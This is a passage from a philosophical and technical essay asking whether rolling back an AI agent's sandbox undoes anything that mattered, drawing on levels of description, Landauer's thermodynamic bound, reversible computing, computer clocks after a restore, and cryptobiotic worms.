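| Lower-level state (*b*, *w*) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |
| Higher-level state *b* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bit returns to its starting value after every second write, but the pair never repeats. Both rows of the table correctly describe the same cell. A rollback resembles the second write, since it restores the value the software reads but leaves the machine with a longer physical history.

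The example also shows that a state can fail to return even when each step is logically reversible. Anyone who knows the pair is (0, 4) can work out that the previous pair was (1, 3). The cell never goes back to (1, 3) because I stipulated that nothing lowers the count. For a real machine, we would need physics to show that nothing can lower it.

List's best-known use of this framework concerns determinism. A system is deterministic at a given level if, however its history begins, there is only one way for it to continue. List shows that a system can be deterministic at a lower level and indeterministic at a higher one. His own example is a diagram of histories over five time steps, but the memory cell can make the same point with one extra rule. Suppose that a cell gets stuck after its fifth write and keeps whatever value it then has. Compare a new cell with a used one that has already had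 two writes, and let both start at 0:

- The new cell reads 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1.
- The used cell reads 0, 1, 0, 1, 1.

Anyone who knows the counts can predict both sequences exactly, but someone who sees only the bits can't tell the cells apart until the fifth reading, when one goes to 0 and the other stays at 1. At the level of bits, the same beginning has two possible continuations. List concludes that it may make no sense to ask whether a system is deterministic without naming a level. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, he applies this to people and argues that questions about what humans can do belong at the level of the human and social sciences, not fundamental physics.

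List doesn't make the same claim about reversibility, but the table shows that the claim holds at least for returning to an earlier state, whether levels are only ways of describing the world or are part of the world itself. Floridi doubts that the world itself comes in levels, while List's framework allows both views.

### The level-shift charge

Neither Floridi nor List discusses rollbacks, so the charge is a reconstruction from their general work. In the argument about sandboxes, the body is described down to its matter, but the sandbox only by its files and processes. If we described the body as coarsely, some of its states would return too, as when a patient's temperature goes back to 37 °C after a fever. If we described the computer as finely as the body, its state would not return. The contrast may therefore come from the choice of observables rather than a difference between bodies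 and machines.

A passage by Seth can be used to test the charge. Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* reports his claim that in computation "only sequence matters", so a microsecond or a million years could pass between two steps without changing the algorithm. Brains, by contrast, exist in continuous physical time and must constantly resist decay.

This seems to compare an algorithm with an organ. A computer running the algorithm also exists in physical time and stops if it loses power, and a list of a brain's successive states would contain no durations either. But Seth can fairly defend the comparison, because he is arguing against computational functionalists, who hold that performing the right computation is enough for consciousness. They chose the level of the algorithm, so he can point out what it leaves out. This defence doesn't show that the running machine has nothing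 at stake, since a functionalist's choice of level doesn't determine what the machine is like.

The critic's first answer to the charge is that the two levels are different for a good reason. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth uses the idea of informational closure. A higher level is informationally closed if knowing the lower-level details would not improve predictions about it. Engineers design ordinary computers so that their software is closed in this way, but there was no evolutionary pressure for brains to be. Seth cites a study in which some of neurons' electrical spikes also protect the cells from a build-up of damaging chemicals. If that is right, a description of the brain's signals that left out the chemistry would miss part of why neurons fire.

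McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, likewise treats a level as well defined if it is closed. A critic can therefore propose a single rule, that each system should be described at its highest closed level. For a computer this is the software, which an operator can restore. A body may have no closed level above its detailed biology, which nobody can restore. The rule would then give different levels for the two systems, and the critic would not be guilty of shifting between levels.

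This answer is strong, but it depends on a claim about brains that nobody has established. Seth says only that closure "may be partially or wholly absent" in biological systems. The answer also shifts the argument from rollback to the separation of software from hardware, and rollback would be only a consequence of that separation.

List's critics have raised a related worry about free will. Menges (2021), in *Free will, determinism, and the right levels of description*, argues that List's account does not rule out the most plausible form of the view that free will and determinism conflict. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, starts from assumptions he thinks List is committed to and builds a probabilistic model in which physical determinism makes it impossible for a person to do otherwise. If Gebharter is right, describing two levels in separate vocabularies doesn't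 show that facts at one have no bearing on the other. Anyone who makes the level-shift charge has to allow for this too. A simple example is the stuck memory cell, where the bit stops changing because of a count that doesn't appear in the bit's description.

### Why the two replies conflict

Someone making the physical-process reply takes the physical level to be the one that counts, and would say that the cell in the memory-cell example never really returns to its starting state. Someone making the level-shift charge asks only that people choose a level and keep to it. They would object to the word "really", because the cell returns to its starting state at the level of bits but not at the level of pairs.

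One good reason to favour the physical level is that if a system's complete physical state returned, its software state would have to return too, because *f* assigns only one software state to each physical state. The software state, however, can return without the complete physical state returning. The physical level is therefore the most demanding test of whether something has been undone, but that doesn't make it the right test of whether anything was at stake.

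The physical-process reply also leaves unclear which physical level it refers to. Bennett (2011) observes in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that one can treat a computer, its power supply and its surroundings as a closed system that obeys reversible laws of motion, even while the computer's logical state evolves irreversibly. Heat and wear belong to a coarser description, which leaves out what each particle is doing. Supporters of the reply are therefore choosing a level too, and they need to justify that choice.

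The two replies also allow different concessions to the critic. Someone who makes the physical-process reply can accept that irreversibility is necessary for things to matter and argue that the physical processes in computers are irreversible. The level-shift reply identifies a gap in the critic's reasoning, and that gap would exist even if nothing in a sandbox mattered to any agent.

Suppose an engineer ran an agent on Landauer's reversible computer, cut off from the outside world, and then ran all its steps backwards, releasing almost no heat. The reply that nothing physical is reversed would lose most of its force. The reply that the comparison shifts levels would still require comparing the machine and a living body at the same level, but a physical comparison would now favour the critic, because the machine would have nearly returned to its earlier physical state and no living body can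 do that.

How much of either reply survives depends on four further points:

- Cost: whether resetting a machine must give off heat, and whether the amount depends on what the agent did. If the cost can be close to zero, heat is a poor basis for the physical-process reply.
- Time: whether the twenty minutes between snapshot and rollback count as part of the agent's history if the restored software has no way to register them.
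- Surviving traces: whether the email and any logs belong to the agent's environment. If they do, the rollback did not restore that environment even at the level of software.
- Influence between levels: whether irreversible changes in the hardware ever alter what the software does, as the worn-out cell altered its bit. If they never do, the critic has a reason to describe the machine by its software alone.

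## Does resetting a machine have an unavoidable thermodynamic cost?

In 1961 Landauer argued that a computer cannot discard information without giving off heat. The Landauer bound, kT ln 2, is the least average heat given off by erasing one random bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. A rollback discards whatever the machine held just before it. The minimum heat this requires depends on the data and on what else the operator keeps, and it can be zero.

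### Where the bound comes from

Bennett derives the bound by sorting a computer's physical variables into two groups. Information-bearing variables, such as whether a memory cell's voltage is above its threshold, encode the data. The remaining variables include the exact positions of the particles, the vibrations of the chip and the state of the surrounding air. Engineers design computers so that small disturbances in these variables do not change the data.

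The derivation also uses the fact that the laws of motion for an isolated system take each exact microscopic state to exactly one later state and never merge two states into one. They can move probability from some microscopic states to others, but they cannot concentrate it in fewer of them. The fine-grained entropy, which measures how widely probability spreads over exact states, therefore stays constant.

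Let S_I be the entropy of the information-bearing variables and S_N the entropy of everything else, both in units of k, and let S′_I and S′_N be their values after some operation. If the two groups are uncorrelated at the start, the total is S_I + S_N. The total is the same afterwards, and a total can never exceed the sum of its parts, so

S_I + S_N ≤ S′_I + S′_N,

which rearranges to

S′_N − S_N ≥ S_I − S′_I.

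The rest of the computer and its surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the data lose. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, and a bit that is certainly 0 has none, so resetting the random bit to 0 adds at least k ln 2 of entropy elsewhere. If surroundings at temperature T absorb this entropy as heat, they receive at least kT ln 2 of heat. Bennett notes that the entropy can also leave in other ways, such as by disordering the arrangement of particles in the environment.

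Physicists often illustrate the bound with a single particle in a box that has a partition down the middle. The particle is on the left for 0 and on the right for 1. Someone who doesn't know where it is can reset the bit by removing the partition and then slowly pushing a piston in from the right until the particle is confined to the left half. Sagawa calculates the work needed to halve the volume V at constant temperature:

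W = ∫ (kT/V′) dV′ = kT ln 2, with V′ running from V/2 to V.

This energy passes into the surroundings as heat. Maroney points out in *The (absence of a) relationship between thermodynamic and logical reversibility* that the old information disappears when the partition is removed, whereas the heat appears only during the compression.

### The bill for one gigabyte

An ordinary rollback takes every possible 10:20 state to the same saved state, so the bound applies to whatever it overwrites. If it overwrites n bits and all 2ⁿ patterns are equally likely, the entropy of the data falls by n ln 2 and the surroundings must receive at least nkT ln 2 of heat.

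At 300 K, close to room temperature, the bound is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K × 300 K × 0.693 ≈ 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ J per bit.

If all 8.59 billion bits of the agent's 1 GiB are random and nobody has another copy, resetting them releases at least about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ J of heat.

This is a tiny amount of energy. A host computer drawing 100 watts would use about 0.19 J in the 1.86 milliseconds that DeltaBox took for an average rollback, roughly 7.5 billion times the minimum for the whole gigabyte. It would use 120,000 J during the agent's twenty minutes of work.

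The gap is smaller for individual switching events, but still huge. According to Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, switching in CMOS, the transistor technology used in ordinary chips, takes about a million times as much energy as the Landauer bound. If writing each bit took that much, the gigabyte would need about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ J. This is only a rough indication, because Thornton's figure is for logic circuits rather than memory, and a real write to storage also has to move the data and run the controller.

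The heat may also come much later than the rollback. DeltaBox leaves the agent's gigabyte in a discarded layer, so an operator could roll back today and erase that data next week, or never if the disk breaks first. In such a system, most of the Landauer minimum heat comes from the erasure rather than from the rollback that removes the old state from the agent's view.

### Random data and known data

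The same reset can be thermodynamically reversible or irreversible, depending on the data. If the bit is random, a slow enough reset is reversible because it only moves entropy from the data to the surroundings.

The operator might instead know that the particle is on the left but use the same procedure anyway. When the partition comes out, the particle spreads into the whole box without doing any work, and the piston then pushes it back. The surroundings still gain k ln 2 of entropy, but the data had no entropy to lose, so the total rises. Bennett calls this wasteful, because the operator could have left the particle where it was.

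Most data in a computer resemble the known bit, since a deterministic program's current state follows from its starting state. In *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle*, Frank (2018) argues that ejecting such data as heat raises total entropy because it destroys correlations. A computed bit is correlated with the other data from which the program computed it. If the machine ejects the bit into its surroundings, they scramble it and the correlation is lost for good. A purely random bit that is correlated with nothing can move into the surroundings without raising total entropy.

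The erasure of a random bit can be thermodynamically reversible, but reversing it restores the uncertainty about the bit without recovering the deleted data. The reverse procedure lets the particle push the piston back out, which returns the work, and then puts the partition back in the middle. The particle is again equally likely to be on either side, so it may now be on the right when it was originally on the left.

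Known data can also be reset with less heat. If a register y holds the same number as another register x, the instruction y := y − x sets y to zero, and y := y + x restores the old value. No two permitted inputs lead to the same output, so there is no minimum heat. This works for any value of x, and nobody has to read it.

The same reasoning covers every rollback. Let D be the data that the rollback overwrites and K everything that the operator keeps. The relevant quantity is H(D|K), the uncertainty about D, in bits, that remains for someone who has K. Before the rollback, the uncertainty about both together is H(K) + H(D|K). Afterwards only H(K) is left, so the least average heat is

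kT ln 2 × H(D|K).

If a program can recompute D from K, then H(D|K) and the minimum heat are both zero. The table applies this to the 1 GiB file.

| Contents of the file | Uncertainty given what the operator keeps | Least average heat at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| Random bits, no other copy | 8.6 billion bits | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ J |
| Independent bits, each 0 with probability 0.9, no other copy | 4.0 billion bits | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ J |
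| Output of a kept program from a lost random seed of 256 bits (all seeds giving different files) | 256 bits | 7.3 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |
| Random bits, identical copy kept | 0 | 0 |
| Output of a program whose code and inputs the operator keeps | 0 | 0 |

These minimums assume a procedure that uses what the operator keeps. A procedure that treats every bit as random, like the one with the piston, gives off at least 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ J of heat in all five cases.

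In the running example, the operator keeps the 10:00 snapshot. If the agent's software were deterministic and received nothing from outside, the operator could recompute the 10:20 state by running the snapshot again, and the minimum heat would be zero. In practice, the website's replies and any random numbers the agent used also shaped that state. Only the uncertainty they introduced adds to the minimum, and that uncertainty may amount to far fewer bits than the files contain.

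### Undoing the steps instead of overwriting the result

Landauer originally thought that most useful computations had to discard information along the way. In 1973 Bennett devised the method mentioned earlier, in which the computer keeps a record of whatever it would otherwise discard, copies its answer, and then runs its steps backwards, using up the record.

For example, a small program squares the number in x, using y and z for intermediate results and c for the answer.

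| Instruction | x | y | z | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y := y + x | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| z := z + x·y | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| c := c + z | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| z := z − x·y | 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| y := y − x | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The last two instructions clear z and y without erasing information, because each subtracts what an earlier instruction added. An ordinary program would set both registers to zero regardless of what they held.

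An uncomputing rollback would run the agent's work backwards from 10:20, through every intermediate state, until the machine was back in its 10:00 state. It would not need a snapshot, and on ideal hardware running slowly enough, it could release as little heat as one likes. An ordinary rollback jumps directly to the saved state, regardless of how the current state arose, and takes about the same time however long the agent has been working.

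*The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) explains that Bennett's original method of reversible computing may need memory in proportion to the number of steps. If a machine ran a billion steps per second and saved the one bit it would otherwise discard at each step, its record would fill about 150 gigabytes after twenty minutes. Later methods need less memory but take longer. Nobody knows whether a reversible machine can always match an ordinary one in both time and memory, up to a constant factor.

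A reversible computer also has to give off more heat to run faster. With no push in either direction, it would wander randomly back and forth along its sequence of states, and Condon and colleagues note that it would take on the order of t² moves to complete t steps. Bennett proposed a slight push forwards, which dissipates a small amount of energy at each step.

Maroney considers another way to recover the energy. The computer runs an ordinary program, gives off heat, copies the answer and then runs the physical process in reverse, drawing the heat back in. Under ideal conditions this would also use no net energy. But the machine would end up in a starting state chosen at random from those that could have produced the answer. An operator who rolled back in this way might get a 10:00 state the machine had never been in.

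### Laboratory tests

Researchers have measured the bound with single particles. In *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (2012), Bérut and colleagues used a glass bead about two micrometres across, suspended in water. A laser that switched rapidly between two points created two neighbouring traps, one for 0 and one for 1. To erase the bit, the researchers lowered the barrier between the traps, pushed the bead towards one side and raised the barrier again. Fast erasures gave off more heat than the bound, kT ln 2, but the average heat fell towards it as the researchers slowed the process.

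Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer made a more precise measurement in *High-Precision Test of Landauer's Principle in a Feedback Trap* (2014). Their apparatus tracked a particle in water and repeatedly applied electrical forces to it, so that it moved as if it were in a double trap. For very slow erasure, the average work was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, compared with the predicted kT ln 2, or about 0.69 kT. In a control experiment, they manipulated the particle in a similar way but left it free to end in either trap, and the average work came close to zero. Individual erasures sometimes took less than kT ln 2, which the bound allows because it limits only the average.

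The control is the most informative part for rollback because it suggests that the thermodynamic cost comes from reducing two possible states to one rather than from moving the particle. Frank finds the experimental results unsurprising because he thinks the bound follows from physics settled for over a century.

The experiments also show why ordinary memory uses far more energy than the bound. A memory needs a high barrier between 0 and 1 so that its data do not change by accident, but Sagawa points out that in this kind of memory, the time needed for slow, efficient erasure grows exponentially with the barrier's height. Neither experiment counted the energy used by the laser, the camera or the computers that controlled the particle, and that energy far exceeded kT.

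### Disputes over the bound

Sagawa and Maroney both deny that logically irreversible operations must be thermodynamically irreversible, a conclusion many writers have drawn from the bound's link between information loss and heat. Maroney gives an example in which the surroundings receive no heat. Someone removes the partition from the box, waits until the particle could be anywhere and puts the partition back. The particle's position now gives no clue to where it was before, so the original bit is lost. Yet if the bit was random to begin with, its probabilities are unchanged and nobody has done any work.

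In the running example, an operator could therefore in principle turn a gigabyte of random bits into a different gigabyte of random bits without releasing any heat. Heat has to be released only when the machine must end in one particular state, so the bound applies to reaching the snapshot and not to losing what happened since.

The minimum heat of kT ln 2 for resetting a random bit assumes that 0 and 1 correspond to equally large regions of physical states. Sagawa shows that the minimum changes if one region is larger. Suppose that 0 occupies two thirds of the box, 1 occupies one third, and both are equally likely. Resetting to 0 leaves the particle with more room than it had on average before. This offsets half of the lost information, so the minimum heat falls to half of kT ln 2. The figures for the gigabyte assume regions of equal size.

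The philosopher John Norton made a more fundamental criticism in *Eaters of the lotus* (2005). He argued that the entropy increase comes from an uncontrolled expansion in the standard erasure procedures, such as removing the partition from the box, and that nobody had shown this step to be necessary. In *Waiting for Landauer* (2011), he also objected to the common assumptions that erasure must compress a memory's range of microscopic states and that uncertainty about random data counts as thermodynamic entropy.

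Erasure still has a thermodynamic cost in Norton's most recent account, *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (2025), which distinguishes between strong and weak erasure. Both must use a single procedure that works whatever the bit's value. Strong erasure must also leave the surroundings in the same state for either value, while weak erasure may leave a trace of the value there. In Norton's example of weak erasure, somebody turns a particle's box on its side, so a particle that was on the left or right is now at the top or bottom. If only the horizontal position counts as the memory, the memory has been reset, but the vertical position still reveals the old value. The discarded layer in DeltaBox is a similar trace.

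Norton finds no minimum entropy increase for weak erasure, apart from the increase needed to control fluctuations. For strong erasure he finds a minimum of k ln 2, which he derives without referring to information. The physical states that began as 0 and those that began as 1 must all end up in the "reset" region. Because the laws of motion never merge two states into one, that region must be at least as large as both starting regions combined, so its entropy is at least k ln 2 higher than that of either one.

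Norton and Bennett therefore agree on the minimum heat for a random bit but disagree about whether total entropy must rise. Bennett treats uncertainty about the bit as entropy that moves from the memory to the surroundings, so the total need not rise. Norton holds that this uncertainty is not thermodynamic entropy, because the partition keeps the particle on one side whether or not anyone knows which. On his view, strong erasure always creates new entropy, even for random data.

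They also disagree about bits that are more likely to have one value than the other. Maroney reduces the thermodynamic cost by first sliding the partition to a position that matches the probabilities, and says that this does not require knowing where the particle is. Norton objects that this procedure needs different equipment depending on whether the particle pushes the partition or resists it. If Norton is right, the second row of the table above should show the full 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ J.

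Norton's other criticism is that nobody can reach even these minimums, because particles fluctuate. A process at this scale can always run backwards by chance, and the odds that it has finished are e^(ΔS/k) to 1, where ΔS is the entropy it creates. An entropy increase of k ln 2 gives odds of only 2 to 1. Odds of 20 to 1 take about 3k, more than four times as much. Resetting each bit of the gigabyte separately with odds of a trillion to one would create about 28k of entropy per bit and dissipate around 10⁻⁹ J in total. That is forty times the Landauer minimum but still far below what any computer uses.

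Several philosophers have defended the bound. Ladyman and colleagues argued in 2007 that a machine which beat it could take part in a cycle that broke the second law of thermodynamics. Ladyman and Robertson (2013), in *Landauer Defended*, upheld this proof against Norton's criticism. Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, then derived the bound from statistical mechanics without ignoring fluctuations or assuming that any process is reversible. If one procedure resets both 0 and 1, and dissipates δ₀ in one case and δ₁ in the other, then

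e^(−δ₀/k) + e^(−δ₁/k) ≤ 1.

A reset procedure can dissipate k ln 2 whether the bit is 0 or 1, or it can dissipate less for one value if it dissipates more for the other. A procedure that dissipates only 0.1k when the bit is 0 must dissipate at least 2.35k when it is 1.

Myrvold concedes that if every real process dissipated as much as Norton thinks, logical irreversibility might not add to the dissipation. But he argues that a slow enough process can come as close to reversibility as one likes on average, even if the heat varies widely between runs. Bennett points to cells, which copy DNA into RNA through chemical reactions that he describes as reversible in practice.

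Part of this disagreement seems to be about what the calculation should include. Myrvold treats the moving walls and electric fields as controls set from outside, and leaves out whatever produces them. Norton treats the memory and everything that acts on it as one system with nothing outside driving it, so the process must create entropy to move forwards. The laboratory tests cannot settle this because they also left the controlling equipment out of the calculation.

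For a rollback, the practical difference is small. The dissipation that Norton argues is needed to control fluctuations occurs in every molecular-scale process, including writing the gigabyte in the first place. Even an uncomputing rollback would therefore have to dissipate some energy, but resetting would not differ from other processes in this respect.

### Energy-recovering chips

Commercial chips waste energy for a reason that has little to do with Landauer. A wire or transistor in a chip acts as a small capacitor with capacitance C, and charging it abruptly to a voltage V turns ½CV² into heat, however slowly the input signal arrives. Adiabatic circuits raise the voltage gradually instead and later return the charge to the power supply. If the voltage rises steadily over a time τ through a resistance R, and τ is much longer than RC, the loss is

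(RC/τ) × CV².

When τ is 20RC, the circuit loses a tenth of the energy an ordinary one would. Slower operation reduces this loss further, but a real circuit also leaks current, and the longer each operation takes, the more energy it loses to leakage.

Thornton explains why such circuits should also be logically reversible. The charge can flow back to the supply only along a path that the circuit's data keep open. If the circuit erases the data, the path closes and the circuit loses the full CV² of the discharge, about a million times the Landauer bound. On this hardware, the energy lost in erasing a bit would be an engineering problem long before anyone came near the physical minimum. Rolling back by overwriting the old state would waste energy that rolling back by uncomputing could recover.

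There has been modest progress towards such hardware. Vaire Computing, a London company where Frank now works, tested a chip called Ice River in August 2025. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Frank says it is the first physical chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply that recovers energy. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the company's first test chip had simple logic, with shift registers and adders, and that the company was concentrating on the logic in its second.

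Designs that exist only in simulation do better. Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, simulated adiabatic circuits in a modern manufacturing process. At reduced speeds, these used up to about five times less energy than ordinary circuits, but some of the remaining losses did not shrink as the circuits slowed. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) describes a design that recycles about 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next. If an ordinary switch uses a million times the Landauer bound, a fivefold saving leaves 200,000 times the bound, and recycling 29/30 leaves about 33,000 times.

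One experimental memory comes much closer. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) reports on a superconducting bit that can flip using an estimated five times the physical minimum energy. It works at −269 °C, about 4 K, where the Landauer bound is only 1/72 of its room-temperature value. But a refrigerator has to move the heat into the room. Even a perfect one would release 72 times as much heat there as it took from the bit, bringing the total back to five times the room-temperature bound, and real refrigerators release more.

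Reversible hardware is unlikely to change agent sandboxes soon. Condon and colleagues say reversible devices are not yet ready for widespread use, and Thornton expects adiabatic circuits to suit highly repetitive calculations rather than general-purpose processors.

### Heat as evidence about rollback

The Landauer bound gives weak support to the claim that a computer changes irreversibly whatever its software does. The minimum heat released by a reset depends on how much information the reset destroys, not on how long the agent ran or what happened to it. In principle, an operator could reset an agent after a year of work without releasing any heat, provided the agent's final state could be recomputed from what the operator kept, while resetting an agent that had spent a few seconds saving random noise would have to release some. If irreversible loss is what makes things matter to a being,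 the bound doesn't measure the relevant kind of loss.

Someone making this reply can instead cite the heat that existing machines give off, which is billions of times greater. That heat is irreversible, but most of it has nothing to do with rollback. The computer would have warmed the room almost as much if the operator had let the agent keep its files at 10:20.

Uncomputing works only if every step can run backwards, including those that involve the outside world. To uncompute the email, the mail server and the recipient's computer would have to run backwards too, along with anything else the message had affected. The website's replies to the login would have to go back where they came from, or the machine would have to keep them. The low minimum therefore doesn't support the claim that nothing in a sandbox is irreversible.

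Uncomputing would also take time. If each step took as long backwards as forwards, a machine that started uncomputing at 10:20 would return to its 10:00 state at 10:40. The login token would by then have been invalid for twenty-five minutes.

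## Does elapsed time count if the software cannot register it?

Neither overwriting nor uncomputing can make it 10:00 again. A computer keeps several clocks, and a rollback affects them differently, so whether the agent can notice the missing twenty minutes depends partly on which clocks it can read.

### Clocks in a restored machine

Wall-clock time is the time kept by clocks in the world. A computer usually checks its wall-clock reading against other clocks over a network, and correcting an error can make the reading jump. Programs that measure durations therefore tend to use a monotonic clock, which only counts upwards. The Linux manual's *time_namespaces(7)* describes two clocks that no program can set. The monotonic clock leaves out any time the computer spent suspended, and the boot-time clock includes it. In the manual's example, the monotonic clock reads about 15 hours 39 minutes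 and the boot-time clock about 21 hours 17 minutes, so the computer had been suspended for about 5 hours 38 minutes.

Suppose the machine in the running example had been on for five hours at 10:00, including one hour asleep. If the operator restores a single process at 10:20 without adjusting anything, all three clocks will be twenty minutes ahead of their 10:00 readings. A program that had 45 seconds left to wait for a reply would time out immediately.

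Linux can hide part of the gap with a time namespace, which gives a group of processes its own monotonic and boot-time readings. According to the Linux manual, developers added the feature to keep these clocks consistent when somebody restores a process or moves it to another computer. The operator sets an offset before the first process enters the namespace. An offset of −1,200 seconds would make the monotonic clock resume at four hours. On a different computer that had been running for ten minutes, the offset would have to be +13,800 seconds. Without it, the monotonic clock would appear to jump back almost four hours, although it should never run backwards.

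Time namespaces don't change the wall clock, because virtualising it would have made the kernel slower and more complicated. But restoring a whole virtual machine also restores its operating system, so its wall clock can resume from 10:00 and stay twenty minutes slow until something corrects it.

| Clock | At the snapshot | Process restored, no adjustment | Process restored in a time namespace | Virtual machine restored, clock not yet corrected |
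|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall clock | 10:00 | 10:20 | 10:20 | 10:00 |
| Monotonic | 4 h 00 min | 4 h 20 min | 4 h 00 min | 4 h 00 min |
| Boot-time | 5 h 00 min | 5 h 20 min | 5 h 00 min | 5 h 00 min |

When the virtual machine corrects its wall clock, the reading jumps forward by twenty minutes. A program that used this clock to time a two-second task across the jump would report twenty minutes and two seconds.

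### Tokens, certificates and leases

A slow clock can make the agent think the login token is still valid, but it doesn't affect whether the website accepts the token. If the agent checks the token's expiry time against a clock that reads 10:00, it will calculate that it has fifteen minutes left and try to log in, and the website will refuse. If the machine has corrected its clock, the agent can tell that the token has expired without contacting the website. Had the operator rolled back at 10:10 instead, the website would have accepted the same token.

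A machine whose clock is behind can wrongly accept or wrongly reject the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, because each certificate has a start date as well as an end date. If the clock reads 10:00 when it is really 10:20, the machine would accept a certificate that expired at 10:15 and reject one that became valid at 10:10.

Hiding the gap can do harm when a program holds a lease, which is a temporary right such as the exclusive right to change a file for sixty seconds. Suppose a storage server outside the sandbox grants this lease to the agent's machine at 9:59:40, and the snapshot preserves the program with forty seconds left. By 10:20 the server has given the file to another machine, but the lease still has forty seconds left according to the restored program's monotonic clock, so the program may overwrite the other machine's work. With an unadjusted clock, the program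 could have detected that the lease had run out. Engineers can prevent the damage by numbering the leases and having the server refuse any change that carries an old number.

These deadlines are conventions about clock readings. If the operator ran a test copy of the website inside the same virtual machine, the rollback would set the website's clock back too, and the token would work again until that clock reached 10:15. An isolated sandbox can therefore restore an expired permission, but it cannot reverse the aging of a carton of milk that somebody left on the desk at 10:00.

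### Hidden gaps and gaps that reach the software

Whether the software can register a gap depends on its inputs. Let sₙ be the state of a program after n steps and iₙ its next input. For a deterministic program with rule F,

sₙ₊₁ = F(sₙ, iₙ).

The gap doesn't appear in this equation. If every input is the same as it would have been without the gap, the program goes through the same sequence of states, whether it resumes after a second or a century. No test the program could run on itself would reveal the gap. But clock readings and replies from websites are inputs too. If one of them depends on the length of the gap, the runs with and without the gap can diverge, as they do when the website rejects the token.

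The restored program also can't distinguish a rollback from a pause. If the operator had frozen the machine at 10:00 and resumed it at 10:20, the agent would have continued from the same state. But in the running example, the agent was working for those twenty minutes. The restored state doesn't record whether anything happened in the gap, so the agent's failure to register the gap isn't evidence that nothing happened.

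A faster rollback doesn't shorten the gap either. Even with DeltaBox, the agent resumes twenty minutes after the moment recorded in its memory.

### Seth's argument from time

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth contrasts algorithms with living things. Only the sequence of steps matters in an algorithm, so gaps between steps make no difference, whereas living things are bound to continuous physical time. He also argues that conscious experience flows instead of moving from one state to the next, so describing the brain as a sequence of states fits neither its biology nor the experience.

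Seth is right about algorithms, but a delay can make a running program fail. For example, a program might balance a light one-metre pole with a weight on top. If the pole is leaning by one degree when the program stalls, the lean grows to about 2.5 degrees after half a second and about 11 degrees after a full second, by which point the pole may be impossible to save. The program's instructions and their order haven't changed, but it now fails at its task. Engineers call such programs real-time systems, because a correct answer that arrives late counts as a failure.

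Seth himself says that computation exists outside time "but computers do not", since it takes energy to keep a 1 from turning into a 0. In ordinary memory chips, the cells leak charge, so the computer typically has to refresh each one about every 64 milliseconds or lose the data. A running computer therefore resists decay continuously, as a brain does. Unlike a brain, it can save its data to disk and switch off, so this contrast again depends on whether software can be separated from hardware.

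A functionalist could respond to the pole example by saying that a mind requires the right computation at the right speed, in contact with a changing world. Seth might not object much. He distinguishes functionalism in general, which he thinks could include continuous physical processes, from the narrower claim that running the right algorithm is enough for consciousness. He borrows the philosopher Tim van Gelder's example of a steam engine's governor. As the engine speeds up, two heavy balls swing outwards and close a valve, which slows the engine down. The governor does this without calculating anything. A digital controller could replace the governor only if it measured the engine's speed and moved the valve in time. Anyone who makes timing a condition for having a mind therefore gives up the view that only sequence matters.

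The claim about the flow of experience is harder to assess. Viewers see smooth movement in a film made of separate frames, so experience can seem continuous even when its source isn't. Seth could answer that the viewer's brain is still working continuously. Nobody has a way to test whether that continuity matters by removing it while leaving the experience in place.

### Organisms that stop

Some animals can enter and recover from cryptobiosis, a state in which an organism's metabolism falls too low to detect. *How long can tardigrades survive in the anhydrobiotic state?* lists drying, cold, lack of oxygen and changes in osmotic conditions among the triggers. *Moss survival through in situ cryptobiosis after six centuries of glacier burial* notes that metabolism during hibernation, by contrast, is low but still measurable.

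*A novel nematode species from the Siberian permafrost shares adaptive mechanisms* (Shatilovich, Gade and colleagues, 2023) describes tiny worms that revived after about 46,000 years. They came from an arctic gopher's burrow about 40 metres below the surface, in ground that had apparently never thawed since the burrow froze. The researchers couldn't date the worms directly, so they dated plant material from the burrow. One revived worm produced more than a hundred generations in the laboratory.

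They also experimented on dauer larvae, a hardy larval stage of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm that biologists often study. The larvae first spent four days in humid air, where they made large amounts of a protective sugar, and then dried out. At room temperature, most of the dried larvae were dead after about ten days. Larvae frozen at −80 °C without drying died immediately. But larvae that were dried and then frozen showed no significant loss of viability after 480 days, and after thawing they had about as many offspring as worms that had never been dried or frozen.

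Elapsed time therefore counted for the larvae on the shelf but made no measurable difference to the ones in the freezer. *Quantum-like decreased embryogenesis time with increased cold exposure time* describes two models of dried organisms, "Sleeping Beauty", in which they don't age, and "Rip van Winkle", in which they do. A snapshot on a well-kept disk resembles Sleeping Beauty, although disks also fail eventually.

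These worms are a problem for the claim that biological systems in general cannot escape continuous time. They also weaken the earlier contrast between a virtual machine, which an operator can switch off on Friday and start on Monday, and an organism, which is dead once it stops. An enactivist could answer that the worms' metabolism may continue at a level too low to detect. Another possible answer is that a frozen worm is only a preserved body that can become alive again, but this means that stopping need not be final. We can't conclude much about consciousness from either answer, since few people are confident that these worms are conscious and nobody has revived a human being from such a state.

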